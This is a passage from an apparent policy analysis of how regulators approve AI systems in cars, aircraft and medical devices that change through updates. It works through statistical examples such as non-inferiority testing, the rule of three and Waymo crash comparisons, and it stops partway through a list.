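1. which approved systems, such as the brakes or steering, the update could affect;
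2. whether it changes any of the parameters that define those systems;
3. whether it adds, alters or switches on any function that the vehicle did not have at approval;
4. whether the old test results still cover the updated vehicle.

If the update affects the approval, the maker has to go back to the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report. Otherwise the maker can release the update once it has recorded its assessment and confirmed that the update passed the maker's own checks.

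So much still depends on the maker's judgement, because the maker decides first whether the authority needs to see the update. A company that wrongly concluded that a retrained pedestrian detector had no effect on braking would release it without outside review. The authority could later discover the mistake from the company's records and withdraw its certificate, but vehicles on the road would already be using the update.

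Newer designs make the maker's assessment harder. A Japanese paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, discusses "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Retraining such a model could affect every driving function. Its maker could rarely be sure that an update changed only one function, so on a cautious reading of the rules, nearly every update would go to the authority.

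The regulation also requires a car that receives updates wirelessly to be able to restore the previous version, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. A sensible maker would keep the previous version available for that case too.

Type approval was also designed mainly for cars that makers are about to sell, so it is awkward to apply to cars already on the road. Proposals from spring 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let makers seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones, and extend an approval after production ends. FIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) would let drivers decline updates unrelated to safety, security or environmental performance. That seems fair to owners, but it would leave more versions in use. FIA also wants the validity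 of a car's AI software to be testable throughout the car's life.

Sending more updates to the authorities would help only if the authorities could assess them. DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) points out that several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but there is no UN framework for assessing AI in safety-critical systems. EU rules fill a little of this gap by requiring data processing to be documented where a system learns continuously. In 2023, OICA called poisoned data (training data that someone has corrupted) a major issue. The documentation could help an inspector look for it, but the inspector would still have to test how the car drives.

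### Learning in flight

Aviation regulators are at least as cautious. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train and freeze before approval. It postponed guidance on models that learn during operation.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can check each new version of a learned system before it flies. A learning system would need safety assurance that continues during operation. The FAA's plans include learning systems, while EASA's guidance leaves them out. Neither document gives manufacturers a way to certify an aircraft that learns in flight.

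Airlines probably lose little if aircraft software isn't allowed to learn in flight. An aircraft can record what happened on a flight, and engineers can use the recordings to retrain the software on the ground, test it and install it on the whole fleet. The improvement comes later than it would if the software learned in flight, but every aircraft gets it, including those that never encountered the situation that prompted it.

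### A plan authorised with the device

Under the FDA's alternative, a maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's methods and meets its limits. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

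FDA staff went through the original version in a webinar on the guidance (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications says exactly what the maker intends to change.
- The modification protocol says how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, and which performance limits each change must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both by itself and combined with the others.

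The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test. These might include retraining the device to improve accuracy, accepting images from another source, or adapting the device to a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. A plan cannot take the device outside its intended use, so a maker could not use a plan to turn a program that looks for lung cancer into one that diagnoses heart disease.

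In the impact assessment, the maker should compare each modified version with the device as it was before any changes. This makes it harder for the device to get worse through a series of updates, each only slightly worse than the last.

The FDA uses the same starting point for competitors. Many American devices reach the market by being substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, a competing manufacturer must compare its new device with the version that preceded any changes under the plan. This keeps the comparison stable, but the new device need not match improvements made to the existing one since then. The French rule for trams, which requires a replacement to be at least as safe as the current system, would be stricter.

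Plans are optional. If the maker cannot resolve the FDA's concerns about a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The maker must then consider whether each change needs a new submission, much as a carmaker does under Regulation 156.

### One device, two updates

Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. The original version finds 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 15% of healthy patients. The company wants fewer false alarms, so its plan allows it to retrain the program every six months on new images from the same types of X-ray machine.

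Before each release, the company must run both the original and the new version on 10,000 X-rays that it never uses for training, 2,000 of which show cancer. The new version must raise clearly fewer false alarms and find about as many cancers. It counts as no worse at finding cancers if its detection rate is less than 2 percentage points below the original's, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. The company must show that any fall in detection stays within this margin even at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the test results.

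| | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,796 | 1,776 |
| Change in detection, in percentage points | | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | | −1.3 to +0.9 | −2.4 to 0.0 |
| False alarms, out of 8,000 | 1,200 | 960 | 800 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

The first update finds 56 cancers that the original missed, but misses 60 that the original found. The standard error depends mainly on these 116 disagreements and is about √116 ÷ 2,000, or 0.54 percentage points. The interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of −0.2, and its worst value, −1.3, is within the margin. The update also produces clearly fewer false alarms, so the company can release it without asking the FDA again. The company records what it did in its quality system and should tell users about the change.

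The second update raises even fewer false alarms. It finds 58 cancers that the original missed, but misses 82 that the original found. The measured fall of 1.2 points is within the margin, but the true fall could plausibly be as large as 2.4, so the update fails.

The company cannot release the second update under its plan. The FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices would apply instead, and they would probably require a new submission. Changing the authorised plan to widen the margin to 3 points would generally require a submission too.

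The company could retrain the program and try again, but each attempt gives a worse version another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the company produced ten versions that were all exactly 2 points worse than the original. Each would have about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%. A good protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh X-rays for each one. Using the same X-rays for years creates a similar problem, since developers may gradually learn which changes score well on them.

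Among 100,000 patients, of whom 500 have cancer, the first update would be expected to miss one more cancer than the original and spare almost 3,000 people a false alarm. An update exactly at the margin would miss ten more cancers than the original. When the FDA authorises the plan, it has to decide whether ten more missed cancers would be acceptable in return for fewer false alarms. A margin of 1 point would protect patients better, but the first update would not have met it. To pass with the same pattern of results, the company would need about 3,500 X-rays showing cancer instead of 2,000.

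The FDA's own example is also a cancer detection system. It highlights possible cancers in live images, and its plan allows retraining to make it faster as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. An update that is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in performance needs no new submission. If the maker then wants a version for a different dose of the imaging drug, it must go back to the FDA, because that change isn't in the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

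### Automatic and local updates

A plan can also cover changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another. The FDA asks makers to say whether each modification is automatic or manual, and whether it applies everywhere or only locally. It regards automatic changes as more complex and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. Advance approval could in principle cover continuous learning, which frozen-version approval almost entirely rules out.

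Suppose the X-ray program retrained itself every night, ran the 10,000-image test and switched to the new version only if that version passed. Each version would have its own test result, even though no person had looked at it. But the program would make 365 attempts a year on the same images, so the company would need much stricter limits or a steady supply of new X-rays.

Local learning is harder to check. A hospital that sees 50 lung cancers a year could measure a change in detection only to within about 7 percentage points, assuming the two versions disagreed as often as in the first update, so it could not tell whether its copy had stayed within a margin of 2 points. The company could test that copy on its central set of X-rays, but the copy may have changed because the hospital's patients differ from those in the central set. Pooling results from similar hospitals might help. Otherwise,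 the plan would have to keep local changes very small.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines re-approval with advance approval. Under Article 43(4), any substantial modification to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if the system keeps learning in service, changes that its provider determined in advance do not count as substantial, provided they were part of the first assessment and appear in the technical documentation.

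This looks much like the FDA's approach, but the amount of outside review varies. The FDA reviews every plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, do the assessment themselves, so no outsider has to approve the list of future changes. But EU medical device law already requires an outside assessor for most diagnostic programs.

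Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must mitigate any loops that remain.

The X-ray program could easily develop such a loop. Suppose it misses ten cancers, and the doctors, reassured by its results, find only four of them. The other six patients go into the hospital's records as healthy. If the company retrains the program on those records, it teaches the program that X-rays like these are normal. If the test images also come from those records, a version that misses such cancers will score better than one that finds them. An update could then meet every limit in its plan and still make the program more dangerous.

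The company could prevent much of this by waiting two years to see which patients develop cancer, or by having doctors examine a random sample of the X-rays that the program passed as clear. Waiting means the program learns from X-rays that are two years old, and extra readings cost money. A regulator who approves changes in advance therefore needs to check where the test labels will come from as well as what score the program must reach.

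The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that other EU safety laws already cover. Driverless cars will remain largely outside both articles, because the AI Act leaves them to vehicle approval law.

### Waiting for the regulator or relying on the maker

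Frozen-version approval delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose a sound update would prevent 0.2 deaths a month across a fleet, and the authority takes three months to review it. Suppose also that one update in twenty has a fault that the maker's tests missed and that would kill ten people before the maker withdrew the update, and that review catches half of these faults.

On average, the delay causes 0.95 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.57 deaths per update, and the review prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25, so in this case the review causes more deaths than it prevents. If the authority took only one month, the delay would cause 0.19 deaths, and the review would be worthwhile. The break-even point is a delay of about 40 days.

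If releasing the update to a few cars first meant that a faulty update killed one person instead of ten, the review would save only 0.025 lives and would be worthwhile only if it took less than four days. The result depends heavily on how often reviewers catch faults that the maker missed, and they will not catch many if they mostly reread the maker's own test report.

Limiting or suspending use of a system can sometimes keep a delay from causing deaths. While the authority reviews a fix for driving in heavy rain, the maker can keep its cars off the road when it rains heavily. A hospital can have doctors read X-rays without the program. In such cases waiting mostly means losing service, so a slower review is easier to justify. It is harder to justify when the old version is already safer than the human alternative and the new one is safer still, because withdrawing the old version would also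 do harm.

Slow reviews can also change how makers behave. A company that expects a three-month review for every significant update may combine several changes into one update, which makes each update harder to check. It may also be tempted to classify borderline changes as not significant.

Advance approval avoids the delay, but the maker then gathers and labels the data, runs the test and decides whether its own product has passed. Because the regulator has fixed the limits beforehand, the maker can't adjust them to suit its results, but it could still choose easy test images or quietly discard bad results. The FDA recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes and their performance requirements, and update the device's labelling with its current performance, which helps outsiders follow the device. A stronger safeguard would be for an independent laboratory to hold the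 test images and report every score, which need not add more than a few days.

### Approving the maker's process

In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a proposal to the UN's group on AI in vehicles that would move approval further away from individual versions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, vehicle makers would have an AI management system covering their data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring of vehicles in service. Regulators would oversee AI through these processes, so they would not need AI tests specific to each product or have to re-approve model updates.

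The Dutch approach goes well beyond the FDA's, because the FDA's predetermined change control plan names the changes and sets limits for them. It is closer to Regulation 156, which already relies on an audit of the maker's procedures, but under Regulation 156 an update that affects the vehicle's approval still goes back to the authority. The Dutch approach would suit makers of end-to-end systems, who may retrain a model every few weeks and can't say in advance which driving behaviors will change.

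But a good process does not guarantee a good update. In the X-ray example, the company followed its procedures both times, and only the performance limit kept the second update from reaching patients. If regulators approved only the process, they would have no rate of harm to compare with the thresholds.

The quality of a process can also decline while its certificate is still valid. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026 that the UN group add ineffective management of changes and the degradation of AI safety processes over time to its list of risks. With a three-year certificate like the one under Regulation 156, a maker that retrained its model every month could release 36 versions between full assessments. The authority could make extra checks, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem and staff able to find it.

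There is also a dispute about who should issue such certificates. Germany reported a case under the existing software rules in which one authority had certified the maker's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that the same authority should certify the system and approve the vehicle. British comments on the proposal warned of huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, since a management system covers the whole company. The dispute would matter more if the certificate replaced re-approval of updates, because the authority that approved a car might then have no direct say over its later versions.

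RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, already expects to stay involved after some approvals. Its slides on exemptions for new vehicle technology describe continued contact with the manufacturer, monitoring in service and an assessment of how software updates affect the exemption. Officials who follow one company this closely may notice problems that a periodic audit would miss, but following every carmaker this way would require many more officials.

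The Netherlands presented its system as an addition to the existing rules on safety, cybersecurity and software updates, so regulators could adopt it without giving up limits on performance. For instance, a maker with a certified process might release updates without waiting for approval, as long as each version met published limits and the authority retested a random sample. The proposal has no legal force so far. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group has received a one-year extension to its mandate and is due to submit a formal document in June 2027.

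## Can a failure rate be shown for a system that keeps changing?

A limit on harm is useful only if someone can find out whether a version meets it. This is fairly easy when errors are common, as with the X-ray program that missed one cancer in ten. Deaths on the road are so rare that checking can take longer than a version stays in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes deaths at a constant rate of r per hour, each independent of the others. The probability that it runs for n hours without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if nobody has died in n hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

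3/n.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This differs from a 95% probability that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe before testing.

A fleet needs 30 million hours without a death to show that its rate is below 1 death per 10 million hours, the EU's example figure. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 16 hours a day, covers 48,000 hours a day and needs 625 days. If its maker updates the software every two months, each version is driven for about 2.9 million hours. Even if nobody dies, those hours show only that the rate is below about 10 deaths per 10 million hours, ten times the EU figure.

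A single death raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 988 days. Even a fleet with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. To have an 80% chance, its death rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the permitted rate.

A fleet of about 31,000 cars could collect 30 million hours of driving in two months, but it would have to do so on public roads, with passengers on board, using a version that nobody had yet shown to be within the limit.

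### What fleets have driven since 2016

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, made this problem widely known in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

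Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the 220.6 million it had reported three months earlier. At that pace of almost 51 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. A few thousand cars can cover the distance that looked impossible for 100. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumed a constant failure rate, and Waymo's software has changed over those miles.

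Even the whole record is too short to show that the EU's example figure is met. At an average of 40 km/h, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours, a little over a third of the 30 million needed. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths statistically, and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

There is much more data on less serious harm. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the company's published percentages, and those for the latest quarter are the June figures minus the March figures.

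| Crashes involving | Human drivers, whole record | Waymo, whole record | Human drivers, April–June 2026 | Waymo, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 161 | 27 |
| An airbag going off | 437 | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The quarter gives a rough idea of how much we could learn about one version if it ran in every car for three months. That is easily long enough to establish that the cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and probably long enough to establish the same for serious-injury crashes. With eight serious-injury crashes expected and none recorded, the rule of three puts Waymo's rate at no more than 3/8, or about 37%, of the human rate. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

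The same quarter provides little evidence of whether the software got worse. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have expected 0.7 serious crashes in those three months. If the rate had doubled, it would have expected 1.4 and still had a 25% chance of seeing none. Injury crashes are more informative because Waymo would have expected 36 at the earlier rate. A 50% increase, to 54, would probably have been noticeable, but a 10% increase, to about 40, would not.

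### How the studies treat software versions

Waymo's record combines all its software versions. The company argues that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely combine even different manufacturers' products when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Recent versions also account for most of the distance because the fleet has grown fast. Combining versions is a reasonable way to find out whether Waymo's cars have reduced crashes so far. Waymo uses a separate set of tests and a safety case, rather than this record, to approve a new release.

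Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. Claims are a useful check because they often cover crashes that are never reported to the police. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. When the comparison was limited to people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so better brakes and other modern equipment explain little of the difference. But the study gives results only for the whole distance, not for each version of the system.

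The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles. The researchers found no deaths in the period. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

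The average combines cities with very different results. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though that figure is based on very few miles.

Teoh and colleagues also combined software versions, but they give some figures by year, which is the closest they come to comparing versions. In Phoenix, Waymo had 10 crashes in 6.5 million miles in 2023 and 20 in 20.9 million miles in 2024, so the rate fell by 37%. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a fall at least that large about one time in six. The researchers note that earlier studies found reductions of 64% and 55%, and conclude that the company is maintaining its safety as the technology develops. These results are some evidence about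 the series of versions, but the studies used different methods and could easily miss one bad release.

Injury comparisons also favour cars that are often empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes.

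Outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for other American robotaxi companies, because the companies must report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require monthly mileage for each location. They also think reading every crash report by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. A regulator who wanted a rate for each version would also need the mileage for each version.

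### Adding what the assessor already knows

The rule of three uses only the driving record. An assessor may also have simulation results, or know that a simple backup system can stop the car when the main software fails. Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution based on such knowledge and update it as the car drives. For rare events, though, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the starting distribution, which nobody can really justify.

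Zhao and colleagues deal with this through conservative Bayesian inference, developed by a group of researchers that includes Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Bishop. The assessor states only part of a belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some engineering target. The method then uses the least favourable starting belief that fits this statement. If no failures occur in n hours, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

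θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)],

where θ is the starting confidence, ε is the engineering target and p is the limit. The table applies this to the EU's example figure, with a target ten times stricter than the limit.

| Confidence at the start that the system meets the target | Death-free hours needed for 95% confidence in the limit | Days for 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 million | 682 |
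| 80% | 17.3 million | 361 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 173 |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 45 |

A version that lasts two months can reach 95% confidence only if earlier tests had already made the assessor about 94% sure, so the driving adds only about one percentage point. The method prevents assessors from adding unjustified detail to their beliefs, but it cannot correct their initial overconfidence.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

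According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only if the car drove them on the same version of the software. On this strict view, the mileage count returns to zero after every update. That seems wasteful when the update changes little, but keeping all the old miles assumes the update did no harm.

Conservative Bayesian inference can give old evidence partial weight, depending on how likely the assessor thinks it is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work through an example in which a car has been driven through a winter and will now be used in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 driving scenarios, and the assessor is initially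 80% sure that the rate is ten times lower than that.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car meets the requirement is 84.4%. Including 1,000 earlier failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it cannot settle whether the car fails more often in summer.

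This example keeps the software the same and leaves combined changes in software and surroundings to future work. Earlier work has applied similar methods to updated cars, but it also needs some assumption that the new version is at least as good as the old one. For a retrained system, the regulator wants to find out whether that is true, so a maker who assumes it without testing the new version has mostly assumed what it needed to show.

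Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini suggest limiting exposure while the evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their approach, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a maker starts with a small deployment and uses each safe period to justify a limited amount of further driving. But the predictions depend on the system staying much the same, so the maker should return to a smaller deployment after a significant update.

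A maker could argue instead that its past versions were all safe, so its process for producing them must be reliable. The rule of three applies here too, with versions in place of hours. After twelve good versions in a row, the share of bad versions that the process produces could still be as high as 22%. Showing that fewer than one in twenty are bad would take 59 good versions in a row, or nearly ten years at one version every two months. Both figures assume that the process stays the same and that someone would have noticed a bad version.

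### Replaying old drives

Simulation offers another use for the old miles. The EU guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues accepts tests in which a maker runs a specific software version through recordings of all the maker's past test drives. The simulator estimates how often the new version would have crashed and how badly. It can run the old version through the same recordings, so neither benefits from easier traffic. Engineers can also vary drives on which the new version only just avoided a crash, for instance by having a pedestrian step out half a second earlier.

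When the new version acts differently from the car that made the recording, the simulator has to predict how other road users would react. If the new version brakes earlier, for example, the recording does not show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simulated results depend on accurate and sufficiently complete descriptions of the scenarios and of the system's limitations. The recordings also contain very few of the situations in which people die.

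Waymo tried to fill that gap by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good test of whether the software avoids deaths that people cause, but it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

A simulator can also generate its own traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated test runs of Autoware Universe, a freely available driving program. Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the program exact data about its surroundings, so the runs tested its decisions but not its perception.

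Measuring a crash rate that high takes few simulated miles. By the same source's figures, a human driver crashes about once in 540,000 miles. Testing a system that good would require simulated traffic that stays realistic for millions of miles. If a simulated driver did something absurd once every 100,000 miles, the resulting crashes could outnumber those caused by the software.

The EU guidance also allows makers to split a rare failure into more common ones that they can measure on the road. Suppose a car kills someone only if its camera and radar both miss a hazard in the same hour. If each sensor misses one once in 3,200 hours, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in the same hour about once in 10 million hours. Showing a rate of one in 3,200 takes 9,600 hours without a miss, which a fleet of 3,000 cars collects in just over three hours of driving.

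Shared causes undermine this calculation, as they do for backup computers. If just 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, the car will exceed the limit by a factor of roughly 30. Retraining both detectors on the same new data could give them a shared weakness without changing either one's failure rate.

### Near misses and other early signs

Junietz and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove automated cars meet any of the usual acceptable-risk levels before they go on sale. They want makers to monitor accidents, near misses and other critical situations, as aviation does, and to issue a correction whenever they find a fault.

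Near misses are useful because they are much more common than deaths. Suppose there is one death for every 100,000 near misses. A fleet exactly at the limit of 1 death per 10 million hours would then have a near miss every 100 hours, and 3,000 cars each driving 16 hours a day would have 480 a day. The maker could detect a 10% increase within a week.

Near misses are a reliable early sign of deaths only if the ratio between the two stays the same, and an update can change it. If a new version has 20% fewer near misses but twice as many deaths per near miss, deaths rise by 60%.

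The ratio of injury crashes to serious crashes among human drivers did not carry over to Waymo. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious ones, but there were three. The human ratio overestimated serious crashes in this case, but a regulator who applied human ratios to another system might underestimate them.

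Makers have also used disengagements, when a test driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as direct evidence of safety. A company could halve its disengagements by removing needless takeovers at empty junctions, without reducing the rare failures that would kill someone.

Another measure doesn't require mileage, so it could cover companies that keep theirs secret. Jang counted how often automated vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes hit the vehicle in front, and how often the vehicle behind hit them. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal. Automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. But if an update made a car brake more suddenly, more drivers would run into it, and the ratio would improve even though the car had become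 more dangerous. Jang found no sign of this in the data so far.

### Which thresholds a regulator can check, and when

Before approval, a regulator can check how a car behaves in chosen situations, which is largely why the British government preferred behavioural tests to a numerical threshold. A diagnostic program's detection rate can also be measured then, because the program will make plenty of errors on a few thousand stored X-rays. Under ALARP, the regulator can check whether the maker has adopted the available safeguards, although estimates of their benefits may depend on failure rates that nobody has measured.

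A positive risk balance is harder to check before approval. Makers can test on public roads with a human supervisor, but the supervisor prevents some of the crashes that would count against the car. The real comparison starts once the cars drive alone, and how long it takes depends on the type of harm being compared. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries and the American average for deaths. It assumes that one version drives 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo gave when its record covered about 170 million miles.

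| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 25 days |
| Death | 0.014 | 222 million | 13 months |

Data from a very large fleet could show within two months that a version causes fewer injuries than human drivers, and probably fewer serious injuries if it is much safer. For a pilot of 100 cars that together cover 5 million miles a year, the serious-injury test would take almost three years. The regulator could check a version in such a pilot for injuries of any kind, but it would have to combine data from several versions to check for serious ones.

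Comparing risks for each group of road users takes longer. In Waymo's latest quarter, its cars injured pedestrians in one crash, compared with about 12 expected from human drivers, which is enough to detect a large improvement. The cars seldom encounter highway workers, so no single quarter's record could show that those workers were any safer.

A maker cannot show that a single version meets a limit of 1 death per 10 million hours if 3,000 cars use that version for two months. A regulator could still apply the limit to the maker's combined record across versions every two years or so, and use injuries and near misses to judge individual versions.

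A rule that no version may be deadlier than the last is even harder to check directly. Each version would need about 600 million hours of driving to distinguish a rate of 1 death per 10 million hours from 1.5 deaths per 10 million hours, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The example fleet would take about 35 years to drive that many hours with each version.

If the whole fleet learned every night, each version would have 48,000 hours of driving, enough to show only that it kills someone less than once in 16,000 hours. If each car learned separately, each version would drive one car for one day, and those 16 hours would reveal almost nothing about how often it kills or injures people.

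## Do updates make approved systems safer or less safe?

Nobody can measure the death rate of each version before the next one arrives, so a regulator has to rely partly on how it expects updates to affect safety. If updates usually make a system safer, approving an imperfect system early and letting it improve could save many lives. If they tend to cause small losses in safety that build up, the public may end up using a system that would have failed the original test.

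### The argument for an early start

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, asked how many people would die while the country waited for perfect driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves set out to answer him. Their report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compares policies that allow the cars to go on sale once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

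In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios for how self-driving cars might be introduced, adopted and improved. They found that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in all of them in the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

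A much simpler model with invented figures shows where such savings come from. Suppose human drivers alone would kill 40,000 people a year. Driverless cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and gain 5 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer, whether or not they are on sale. Once they are on sale, their share of traffic grows by 3 percentage points a year.

| Policy | Deaths prevented over 30 years |
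|---|---|
| Release at 10% safer, then keep improving | 453,000 |
| Wait until the cars are 75% safer, in year 14 | 165,000 |
| Wait until year 14, after which people adopt the cars twice as fast | 323,000 |
| Release at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 56,000 |

Early release prevents 120 deaths in the first year. By year 30 it prevents 32,400 a year, because the cars are much safer and do 90% of the driving. The later improvement therefore matters far more than the initial 10% safety advantage. If the cars stayed 10% safer for 30 years, they would prevent only about a third as many deaths as waiting for better cars would.

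RAND expects cars to improve more quickly once they are on the road, which would strengthen the case for early release. But driving experience makes cars safer only if engineers notice the faults and correct them without creating others. They can do some of that work with simulators and supervised test drives before any car goes on sale.

A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a car had reached the 10% mark. It would need about 44 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that a car 10% less deadly than the American average was safer. Waymo would take more than 200 years to cover that distance at 4 million miles a week. In practice, a regulator following the 10% policy would approve cars it believes are slightly safer than human drivers, and some of them might be slightly worse.

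A disastrous update could also lead to a ban that uses up most of the lead gained by releasing the cars early. In the simple model, that lead is 13 years, so a ten-year ban would leave three.

### Ten small losses

Suppose a regulator allows each update to a cancer-detection program to lower the share of cancers it finds by up to 1 percentage point. The original finds 90%. After ten updates that each lower it by the full point, the program finds 80% and misses 100 more cancers in every 1,000, although every update met the rule. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last and still count as no worse.

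Updates can gradually reduce detection without anyone intending it. A company may accept a small loss each time to reduce false alarms or make the program faster. Careful testing doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the company with the chest X-ray program uses a non-inferiority margin of 2 points but compares each version with the last one instead of the original. An update that is truly half a point worse has about an 80% chance of passing the test on 2,000 X-rays showing cancer. With four times as many X-rays, it would pass almost every time, because half a point is within the margin. Ten such updates would reduce detection from 90% to 85%.

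Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They treated a series of updates as a series of statistical tests and simulated different rules for approving them. Some were simple rules that a regulator might plausibly choose, with no guarantee about how many bad updates would get through in the long run. The researchers also designed two rules that do limit this:

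- aACP-BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals.
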